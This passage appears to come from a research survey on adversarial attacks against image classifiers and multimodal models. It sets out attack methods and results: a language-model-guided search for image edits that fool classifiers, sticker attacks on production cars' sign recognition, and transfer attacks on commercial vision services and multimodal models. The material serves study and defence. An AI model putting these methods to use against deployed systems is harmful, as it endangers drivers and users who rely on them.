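The five classifiers scored 80.0 per cent on rotated views that EfficientNet had identified and 54.2 per cent on those it had missed, where guessing would score 50. People did about equally well on both groups. The classifiers therefore shared many of EfficientNet's failures, but people didn't. Part of the classifiers' gap between the two groups may come from the wrong names offered as choices. When EfficientNet had failed, the wrong name was its own answer, which a similar network would also be likely to assign a high probability to.

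Gemini's score shows that training a model on images does not inevitably cause these failures. Still, random poses are an easier test than poses an attacker chooses. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from a single photograph of an object and searched for a distribution of harmful rotations, positions and sizes. They used a second model to steer the search away from pictures that looked distorted or physically impossible. OpenCLIP's and BLIP-2's performance fell by 65 to 80 per cent on recognition tasks, and GPT-4o's fell by nearly half on captioning and answering questions.

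More recent tests also give mixed results. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3, an image encoder, generally did best on unfamiliar viewpoints but was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands seen from extreme angles. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Plummer (2026) reports that 24 vision-language models did little better than chance at judging which way objects were facing. A model could fail that test and still name the objects correctly, so the result is only indirect evidence about poses that cause misclassification.

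### Editing instructions as a family

Weather and backgrounds lack the natural numerical settings that poses and rotations have. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) specifies each change with a sentence instead. An image editor alters a photograph according to an instruction, such as to surround the object with heavy fog. The attacker sees only the classifier's confidence scores and can test at most 100 pictures per photograph.

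The search for an instruction goes in rounds:

1. A language model that can also view images proposes three instructions, one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the object's material or colour.
2. The editor carries out each instruction, and the classifier scores the three pictures. An instruction's attack score is the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label minus its confidence in the correct one, so a score above zero means an error.
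3. The search joins the best instruction to the others with "and", one at a time, and keeps a combination only if it raises the attack score.
4. If a picture fools the classifier, the language model compares it with the original. It accepts the picture only if the main object is still the same and the edit looks plausible.
5. If no picture passes, the language model receives the scores and any objections. It then proposes more specific versions of the best instruction and avoids what the weaker ones had in common.

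On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, the attack succeeded between 77.9 and 97.7 per cent of the time against eight classifiers. Successful attacks needed an average of 6 to 14 pictures. The altered pictures also fooled ten other classifiers an average of 49 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on which classifier the search had used.

Song and colleagues then tested whether an instruction found for one image also works on new images of the same class or on other models, which they call prompt-level transferability. For example, if "heavy fog" made a classifier fail on one photograph of a lighthouse, the test would add heavy fog to 50 other lighthouse photographs. They applied the instructions unchanged to 21,500 unseen photographs from 430 classes and tested eleven classifiers. The success rate is the share of all 21,500 photographs that a classifier got wrong after editing. If the search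 had found no instruction for a class, that class's photographs counted as failures of the attack.

| Search used | Same classifier | ResNet-50 | MambaVision (lowest) | Adversarially trained Inception v3 (highest) | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 36.7% | 49.5% | 31.6% | 58.0% | 43.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 34.6% | 50.1% | 32.1% | 57.8% | 43.8% |
| ViM | 39.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% | 55.6% | 41.8% |

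The success rate against each target classifier hardly depends on which classifier the search used. Instructions found on Swin even worked better on ResNet-50 than on Swin. This suggests that the instructions make pictures harder for classifiers in general, rather than exploiting a weakness of one classifier. However, much of the original success was specific to the photographs used in the search. The search fooled Swin on 89.3 per cent of those photographs, but the same instructions fooled it on only 36.7 per cent of new ones.

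Even these rates overstate the effect of the instructions, because they include errors the networks would have made without them. In the rotation study, an ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong on 24 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If the network tested here was similar, such errors could account for up to half of its 49.5 per cent. A simpler version of the attack, which did not use guided search or combine instructions, reached averages of 27 to 31 per cent. The full search added 12 to 15 points, though part of the gain may come from finding instructions for more classes.

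The edited pictures may also not have kept their labels. The same language model proposed the editing instructions and checked the results, and no person confirmed its decisions. An instruction to change an object's material could make a recognisable object ambiguous in some photographs but not others. A test that included human labels, the error rate on unedited photographs, and a harmless edit as a control would show how much of the 42 to 44 per cent belongs to a family of adversarial examples.

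### The case of the overturned bus

A classifier may recognise school buses on the road but fail when they are lying on their side or roof. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this kind of failure on the boundary between adversarial attacks and inputs unlike the training data. An attacker could choose such a picture, but an accident could also produce one.

These pictures count as adversarial examples only if the correct label is still "school bus". Knowing that a picture was made from a computer model of a bus isn't enough to establish this, because the picture may show only a dark underside or a few yellow pixels. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of assigning every possible pose to a class ill-posed. People therefore need to judge the pictures without knowing the answer and with as much time as they want. The 40-millisecond results are useful for studying human vision, but a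 person who misses the bus at a glance and then recognises it has confirmed the label.

The 98.9 per cent human score is good evidence that objects keep their labels in many unusual poses, but choosing between two names is easier than naming an object unaided. A stricter test would offer many plausible names and an "unclear" option. The tester should then count failures only among the pictures that people recognise. If people identify the bus in 400 of 1,000 random views and the classifier misses it in 300 of those 400, the failure rate is 75 per cent, regardless of how the classifier labels the other 600.

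With that check in place, the overturned buses form an attack family, because one rule, "a school bus rolled onto its side or roof", describes them and anyone can use it to produce new ones. The existing results suggest that many of these would be misclassified, but they don't give a rate for this rule. Inception v3 correctly labelled 3.48 per cent of random school-bus poses, which included upright and overturned buses, both near and distant. The failures recurred in YOLOv3, which identified the bus in only four of 1,350 poses that had fooled Inception v3, compared with 18 of 30 that Inception v3 had labelled correctly.

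The failures also point to a gap in the training data. Alcorn and colleagues searched ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training photographs of school buses for the closest matches to the failing poses and found nothing that looked similar. They searched using AlexNet's representations, so they could have missed similar photographs that AlexNet represented differently. For soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, error rates in random poses were only 4 to 5 per cent. More training data seems to help. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 per cent on unusual poses, but by only 14.5 per cent for the best network, which was trained on a very large dataset.

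The two descriptions are compatible, because the family describes which pictures fail and the gap in the training data may explain why. Fixing the problem depends on how wide that gap is. When Alcorn and colleagues added failing poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven new objects from the same classes it was still 89.2 per cent. The network had apparently learned those particular objects, or shortcuts such as their plain grey background, rather than how a bus looks upside down. A fairer trial would be to train the network on hundreds of different overturned buses against varied backgrounds, then test it on new ones. If the errors persisted, missing poses would not be enough to explain them.

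## Whether resisting one attack protects against others

Alcorn and colleagues tested how far AlexNet's new protection extended by using objects left out of its training. A researcher can test types of attack the same way, by training a network against attack A and then trying attack B, which was left out of the training. If B succeeds less often than before, the two attacks probably relied on some of the same weakness. If B succeeds just as often, the training did not remove any weakness that B relies on, and a defender still has to stop B separately.

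### The inference and its weak point

To make the test exact, let acc_B(M) be the accuracy of network M under the worst change that attack type B permits. The test needs three networks of the same design: M₀ with ordinary training, M_A trained against A, and M_B trained against B. The carry-over from A to B is then

carry-over = (acc_B(M_A) − acc_B(M₀)) / (acc_B(M_B) − acc_B(M₀)).

A carry-over of 1 means that training against A protects against B just as well as training against B does. At 0, training against A gives no protection against B, and below 0 it makes B more effective.

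Nobody can compute the worst change for a deep network, so researchers measure accuracy under the attacks they can run. This can overstate protection, because training may hide the gradients that lead to adversarial images without removing the images. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it with ℓ2 changes of length up to 2. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 78.1 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for an ordinary network and 74.7 per cent for one trained against ℓ2 attacks. The carry-over, meaning the gain in accuracy divided by the gain from training against ℓ2 attacks, seemed to be slightly above 1. When they added an attack that uses only the network's outputs rather than its gradients, accuracy fell to 11.3 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for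 the ordinary network, and the carry-over fell to about 0.04.

The cause was the network's first layer, which had learned filters that respond only to pixel values above 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.3 can't raise them enough to activate these filters. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but the filters have zero gradient at a black pixel, so projected gradient descent can't identify which pixels to raise.

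Attacks computed on other models can reveal that a network's gradients are hidden. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks misclassified 36.3 per cent of images under a one-step attack computed on Inception v4, about ten percentage points more than under one computed on the network itself. An attacker with full access to the network should do better than one without it, so a result like this suggests that the white-box attack is failing because the gradients are hidden rather than because the network is robust.

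Hidden gradients can only make a network look more robust than it is, because an attack may fail from a poor search even when adversarial examples exist. A finding that resistance to one attack does not protect against others is therefore more reliable than a finding that it protects well, since it rests on successful attacks, each of which proves an error.

### Carry-over between types of change

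Tramèr and Boneh measured accuracy under several strong attacks of each type. The last column of the table shows the carry-over formula applied to their results. For CIFAR-10, the budgets were 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1, where the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels.

| Data | Trained against | Tested against | Ordinary network | Trained network | Network trained on the test attack | Carry-over |
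|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 53.4% | 71.0% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0.0% | 16.4% | 66.2% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | Rotation and shift | 5.9% | about 9% | about 83% | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation and shift | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.00 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 12.4% | 68.0% | 78.5% | 0.84 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 8.5% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 0.67 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.4% | 91.1% | 0.00 |

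Some types of pixel change, such as ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, clearly share a weakness. Pixel changes and rotations share almost none, since resisting either barely protects against the other. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret because protection carries over three times as well in one direction as in the other. The two norms have no common scale, so this asymmetry may only mean that the ℓ1 budget was harsher.

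In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, for 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The attacks were changes limited by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, changes to the frequency components that JPEG files store, and elastic deformation, which warps the image. Training on large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against those deformations and lowered it against every other type of attack. This held across the whole range of sizes, so an unlucky choice of size can't explain it. Training against ℓ2 attacks protected slightly less well against ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training, the most common defence, but better against everything else.

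### Why protection against two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some tasks no network can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Their example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. Each weak feature is nearly useless on its own, but their sum has an average of 200 in one class and −200 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98 per cent of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can shift the sum by 400, enough to make it look like a sum from the other class, while changing x₀ by at most 0.04. An ℓ1 attack with a total budget of 2 can reverse x₀, but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2.

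When the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an example from class +1, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An example from class −1 whose strong feature has been reversed by the ℓ1 attack has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two apart, so labelling more of one correctly means labelling more of the other incorrectly. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100 per cent, which is no better on average than guessing.

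A similar argument applies to rotations and shifts, which can move x₀ and hide it among the weak features. A network can resist this by ignoring x₀, but then it must rely on the weak features alone, which the ℓ∞ attack reverses.

The proof shows that two attacks can exploit entirely different evidence, so training against one may make a network rely more on the evidence that the other exploits. This conflict seems weaker on real photographs. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks did more damage to each image, it resisted both on 61.1 per cent of images. Without any conflict, they could have expected at most 66.2 per cent. The same network resisted the ℓ1 attack alone on 62.5 per cent of images, so nearly every image that survived the ℓ1 attack also survived the ℓ∞ attack. Some photographs may be easy to classify robustly, whatever the attacker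 does.

A network that resists two attacks separately can be more vulnerable to a mixture of them. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations resisted both attacks, used one at a time, on 65.7 per cent of images, but only 56.0 per cent when the attacker could divide the allowed change between them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference from linear models, where an attacker gains nothing by mixing changes from two norms but does gain by adding a rotation.

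### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces a test with six attacks that are kept out of training: ℓ1 changes, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, and patterns resembling fog, snow and striped noise, which an optimiser adjusts to cause errors. The score for each attack is the network's accuracy summed over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the same sum for the best accuracies achieved by training directly against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack.

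| ℓ∞ budget in training (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the average score on attacks that the network had not trained on, which is good evidence that the attack types share some weakness. Budgets above 8 improved protection only against ℓ∞ changes and reduced it against the others. Errors on clean images explain only part of that decline, because clean accuracy fell by 16 per cent of its value between budgets of 4 and 32, while the unforeseen score fell by 25 per cent. The most general defence, the best network trained against ℓ2 attacks, scored 50.7, which is about half the protection of a defence designed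 for each attack.

More recent networks have the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and compared their robustness to ℓ∞ attacks with that to attacks in several norms. The average over the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than the ℓ∞ figure, and the worst case was 23.5 points lower. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks, as they had been in 2019.

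Training against several norms at once helps, but accuracy remains low. Researchers usually report union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialised sub-networks. On small CIFAR photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.23 per cent, against 15.86 and 15.21 per cent for two earlier methods. On 100 ImageNet classes, its union accuracy was 39.65 per cent and its accuracy on clean images was 73.58 per cent. Its accuracy on the CIFAR photographs under ℓ1 attacks alone was 28.40 per cent, so at least a tenth of all the images survived those attacks but failed under another norm. The different attacks therefore did not all succeed on the same images, whereas in the ten-class experiment of 2019 they nearly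 did.

A defender can also add protection as new attacks appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that training a network further on a new attack tends to undo its resistance to earlier ones. They derived a limit on how far apart two attacks can be. If s₁ and s₂ are the farthest that each attack can move the network's output scores for an image, the difference between the network's average losses under the two attacks is, with high probability, at most

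M · (average of s₁ + s₂) + D.

M measures how fast the loss can change as the scores move, and D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images grows. Dai and colleagues therefore penalised large movements of the scores. In experiments that introduced ℓ2 changes, small spatial distortions and colour changes one after another, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 percentage points.

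The limit depends only on how far each attack moves the scores, not on whether both attacks use the same patterns. A defence that makes the scores less sensitive to everything will weaken two unrelated attacks, so resistance to both does not establish that they belong to the same family. Dai and colleagues found that even a penalty based on random noise, which is not modelled on any particular attack, improved resistance to unforeseen attacks when applied during initial training. High carry-over is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness when the defence is narrow, because a narrow defence has fewer other ways to weaken both attacks.

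### Training on attacks from other models

Ensemble adversarial training is a narrow defence of this kind, and it tests whether the family extends across models. Some of the training images have perturbations computed on fixed, separately trained networks. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradients, as it can when one-step attacks are computed on the network itself.

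*Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested the defense with attacks from Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had supplied training images. The attacks included five methods applied to each network and to all three together, and the table gives the error rate under the most successful attack.

| Network and training | Clean error | Worst error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
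| Inception v3, own one-step attacks | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, own one-step attacks | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the error that transferred attacks caused, measured above the clean error, by 64 per cent for Inception v3 and 73 per cent for Inception-ResNet v2. Protection therefore extended beyond the networks used in training, but not very far, since those were also Inception networks and ResNets. Multi-step white-box attacks worked about as well after ensemble training as after training on one-step attacks.

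A 2017 competition was a harder test of the method, because other teams designed the attacks. The Inception-ResNet came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3 per cent accuracy, and most of the later entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 11.8 per cent under some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6 per cent, from an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

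Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, tested the idea on a much wider range of models. They assume an attacker who downloads a public model and computes an attack on it, but can't train a new model or send the target many test images. With 24 public models and 11 attack methods, this attacker has 264 options. The defender trains on only three or four of them, all using projected gradient descent. The source models come from groups that differ in their training: ordinary, adversarial with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial with an ℓ2 budget, and training to resist blur, noise and similar damage. (For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues left out the ℓ2 group because few such models were available.)

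| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.1% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Worst attack used in training | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| Worst of all 264 attacks | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarially trained network, worst of 264 | 68.8% | 32.8% | 36.2% |

The roughly 260 attacks left out of training lowered accuracy by at most 7.6 percentage points more than the few included in it. Training on all 24 models instead of four improved worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point. Combining one source model from each group into a single attack didn't help the attacker. These figures are for an attacker who uses the same attack on the whole dataset. An attacker who could try several on each image would probably do more damage.

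How the source models were trained mattered more than their architecture. On CIFAR-10, leaving the ℓ2 source out of training lowered worst-case accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the damage-resistant source lowered it by 31.7. Training against the ℓ2 source alone gave more than 80 per cent accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training against an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against attacks from the ℓ2 group.

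Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks lie in a low-dimensional space. Their measurements support this best for the adversarially trained sources, whose perturbations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23 within a group. Perturbations from ordinary and damage-resistant models were less similar, but training on one damage-resistant source still gave more than 80 per cent accuracy against the ordinary group. The same defence can therefore work against perturbations that point in quite different directions.

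White-box projected gradient descent reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0 per cent, so its gradients weren't hidden and plenty of adversarial directions remained around each image. Training had mainly removed the directions that attacks on public models tend to find. This is good evidence that transferred attacks form a much smaller family than all the attacks that can fool the network. An attacker who can query the target may find the others. When the defender added no random noise to the images, a search with 1,000 queries per image left the CIFAR-10 network with 8.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.3 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

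### Weaknesses that robust defences share

Defences can also have weaknesses in common. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that methods designed to produce similar robust behaviour leave similar weaknesses behind, so that breaking one public defence may expose private ones. This would matter to a company that keeps its defence secret or switches at random among several. They tested three kinds of system at a budget of 4/255:

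- **Classifiers:** four ordinary and four adversarially trained networks.
- **Purifiers:** eight programs that clean an image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it. Some blur or compress the image, while others add noise and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures.
- **Vision-language encoders:** CLIP and three adversarially trained encoders, each connected to the same language model, which answers questions about pictures.

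An attack computed on the ResNet-50 alone fooled the eight purified systems on an average of 16 per cent of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues then computed a simple attack through a fast diffusion purifier that was not among the eight. This attack fooled the eight systems on an average of 79.5 per cent of images, ranging from 58.0 to 96.2 per cent. The average they report is 80.4 per cent because it includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier. The purifiers cause errors on 2 to 13 per cent of images even without an attack, but these are a small part of the total.

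The choice of surrogate matters a lot, however. Attacks computed through a simple blurring filter fooled the other blurring system on every image, but succeeded on only 7 to 13 per cent of images against four of the five diffusion purifiers. So breaking a weak purifier didn't generally help against strong ones. All the systems also used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the successful attack fooled it on 87.6 per cent of images even without a purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of changing the purifier. An attacker who didn't know the classifier would also need the attack to transfer between classifiers, and attacks at this budget rarely transferred between ordinary ones.

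For adversarially trained classifiers, the average transfer rate was 5.8 per cent. White-box attacks, which are computed on the target itself, succeeded on 14 to 42 per cent of images, so transferred attacks succeeded between a tenth and a third as often. White-box attacks on ordinary classifiers nearly always succeed but seldom transfer. Robust classifiers therefore seem to have fewer weaknesses than ordinary ones but to share a larger fraction of them, which fits their usefulness as surrogates.

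Attacks transferred even more readily among the three robust encoders. An attack on one of them, FARE, fooled the system using another, SimCLIP, on 11.6 per cent of images, while an attack computed on the SimCLIP system itself fooled it on 12.8 per cent. Attacks on the original CLIP hardly affected any of the robust encoders. Researchers made both FARE and SimCLIP by training CLIP further in similar ways, so their common origin may explain part of the overlap.

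To look for a cause, Wang, Zheng and colleagues drew adversarial sensitivity maps for classifiers and encoders. Each map marks a pixel value +1 or −1 according to the sign of the loss gradient there, or 0 if the gradient is very small. The cosine between two models' maps measures how much the models are sensitive to the same changes. Robust classifiers resembled one another but not ordinary classifiers, and the encoders followed the same pattern. The sensitive pixels of robust models tended to lie on the main object.

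Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so their maps come from experiments with random noise. A pixel value gets 0 if noise in the input barely changes the purifier's output there, −1 if the output always moves the same way regardless of the noise, and +1 if it still depends on the noise. Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity, but this is weaker evidence than the similarities between classifiers. If two unrelated purifiers each had +1 at a random 80 per cent of pixel values and 0 at the rest, their maps would have a cosine of about 0.8. The maps also record responses to random noise, which are weak evidence about the particular direction an attacker would choose.

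All of this evidence concerns transfer within one type of defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test whether an attack on a robust classifier also gets past a purifier, or the reverse, and they excluded detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. A defender who combines different types may therefore avoid much of the shared weakness, but testing this would require an attack designed against the whole combination.

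## How far attacks reach deployed vision systems

In the purifier experiments, the attacker could use the same classifier that made the final decision. Someone attacking a commercial product rarely can, because companies don't usually publish their networks or training data. The network is also only one part of the product. Software may shrink, crop or compress a picture before the network receives it. Afterwards, other software may combine the answers from many video frames or discard the less confident ones, and a person may look at the result. An attack has to survive all of these steps to do any harm.

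It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a product has worked. A laboratory classifier picks one label from a known list, but a commercial service may return several labels from its own list, each with a confidence score. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a baseball photograph that Amazon's service labelled "sports" (91.7 per cent), "sphere" (86.7) and "baseball" (78.9). All three are right, but a laboratory test that accepts only the top label would count "sports" as an error.

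### Commercial image-recognition services in 2022

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained their own surrogate models on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, with nine attacks in all. They applied each combination to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 images. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit of about 25/255), which left faintly visible noise in some pictures.

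To score the answers, the researchers listed by hand the labels each service could reasonably give each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50 per cent for Google and AWS and below 10 per cent for the other two. They counted how often no acceptable label remained and how often the answer included the surrogate's wrong label. The table gives the averages for attacks computed on ResNets.

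| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Both columns cover all the images sent, so they include any mistakes the services would have made on the unaltered photographs. Mao and colleagues take the second column as evidence that targeted attacks can work on real services, contrary to an earlier finding that they almost never transfer. They may be right, but rates this low need to be compared with the labels the services give unaltered photographs.

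The services also rank differently in the two columns. Aliyun lost the correct label least often but gave the surrogate's wrong label almost as often as Google did. The choice of service explained about 65 per cent of the variation in how often the correct label was lost, far more than the attacker's choices of surrogate and attack did.

Several laboratory findings did not hold on these services:

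- **Simpler surrogates transfer better.** The depth of a ResNet made no difference for object photographs, and a 16-layer VGG did better than both shallower and deeper ones. However, Mao and colleagues measured simplicity by depth, while Demontis and colleagues had varied regularisation, so both results could be right.
- **VGG networks make the best surrogates.** No architecture was consistently best.
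- **Attacks transfer better when the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label is far ahead.** Raising this lead often didn't help. The lead in probability was a better guide.

Pretraining the surrogates on all of ImageNet made them more accurate but had a mixed effect on transfer. The services lost the correct label slightly less often and gave the surrogate's wrong label slightly more often. As in the laboratory, the one-step fast gradient sign method transferred better than projected gradient descent. It also transferred better to classifiers with hand-built features.

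A test with random noise casts doubt on how much of this success came from shared weaknesses. The researchers moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These images produced error rates of 39.1 per cent on Google, 36.7 on Baidu, 25.4 on Aliyun and 16.5 on AWS, all higher than the averages for the designed attacks. The comparison probably favours noise, because those averages include attacks that make the smallest change they can, and because noise is most likely to fool a surrogate on photographs that are already hard to classify. Even so, if noise chosen without any gradient succeeds this often, much of the designed attacks' success probably came from the size of the change. The error rate correlated at more than 0.8 with the ℓ2 length of the perturbations, but at most 0.41 with their largest change to any pixel.

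### Traffic signs and production cars

As a car approaches a sign, its sign recognition system views the sign from many distances and angles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed adversarial signs could consistently fool the system in a commercial car. To find out whether such attacks work on cars in general, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from top-selling brands in the United States. They don't say which result belongs to which car.

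One study tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. The researchers computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates for the systems in four cars. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times on a sunny rooftop car park, driving at 5 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when it should have.

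| Attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The cars read every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The laboratory rates also did not predict which attack would work, since the attack with the highest rate failed on every car.

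Both successful attacks were on the stop sign, against the car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car still read the speed-limit sign under all six versions of the attacks, so the weakness didn't extend to every kind of sign it reads.

Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't public. On their own surrogates, the rebuilt attacks came close to or exceeded the published success rates, so poor rebuilding is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Map data can't explain them either, because the signs stood only temporarily on a roof.

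This may be partly because some cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. If a car stores signs this way, an attack that hides a sign must work during the whole approach, because one correct detection is enough to store it, while an attack that shows the car a fake sign needs to work only once.

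Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack fools the detector in period j with probability fⱼ. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate the success rates as

hiding a sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five periods, hiding a sign succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and showing a fake one about 97 per cent. In tests on six academic detectors, the three hiding attacks had an average success rate of 39.1 per cent per video frame, which fell to 12.6 per cent when memory was taken into account.

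These estimates treat the periods as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 18, so the true success rate for hiding may be higher. The low speed of the test also gave the cars on the roof many more chances to detect the sign than they would have on a normal road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30.

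Memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed, because they never fooled the one car without it. The car that was fooled had memory. The vehicle tests also covered only hiding attacks, so they don't show that these cars would resist fake signs, where memory helps the attacker. On the academic detectors, the estimated transfer rate for SIB was 64.2 per cent for fake signs and 12.4 per cent for hiding.

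A driver may still see a road sign that the display fails to show. The driver is a weaker safeguard if the car responds to signs automatically, or if the driver has come to rely on the display.

### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Recent attacks on them start with two unrelated photographs, a source and a target. The attacker alters the source until public image encoders represent it much like the target, then asks a commercial model to describe the altered photograph. Many of these encoders are CLIP encoders, as in X-Transfer, but these attacks compute a new perturbation for each pair of photographs.

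*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of source and target images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The commercial model being tested described both the altered source image and the real target image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares the new attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average. The results for the last five models come from a separate test in August 2026.

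| Model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
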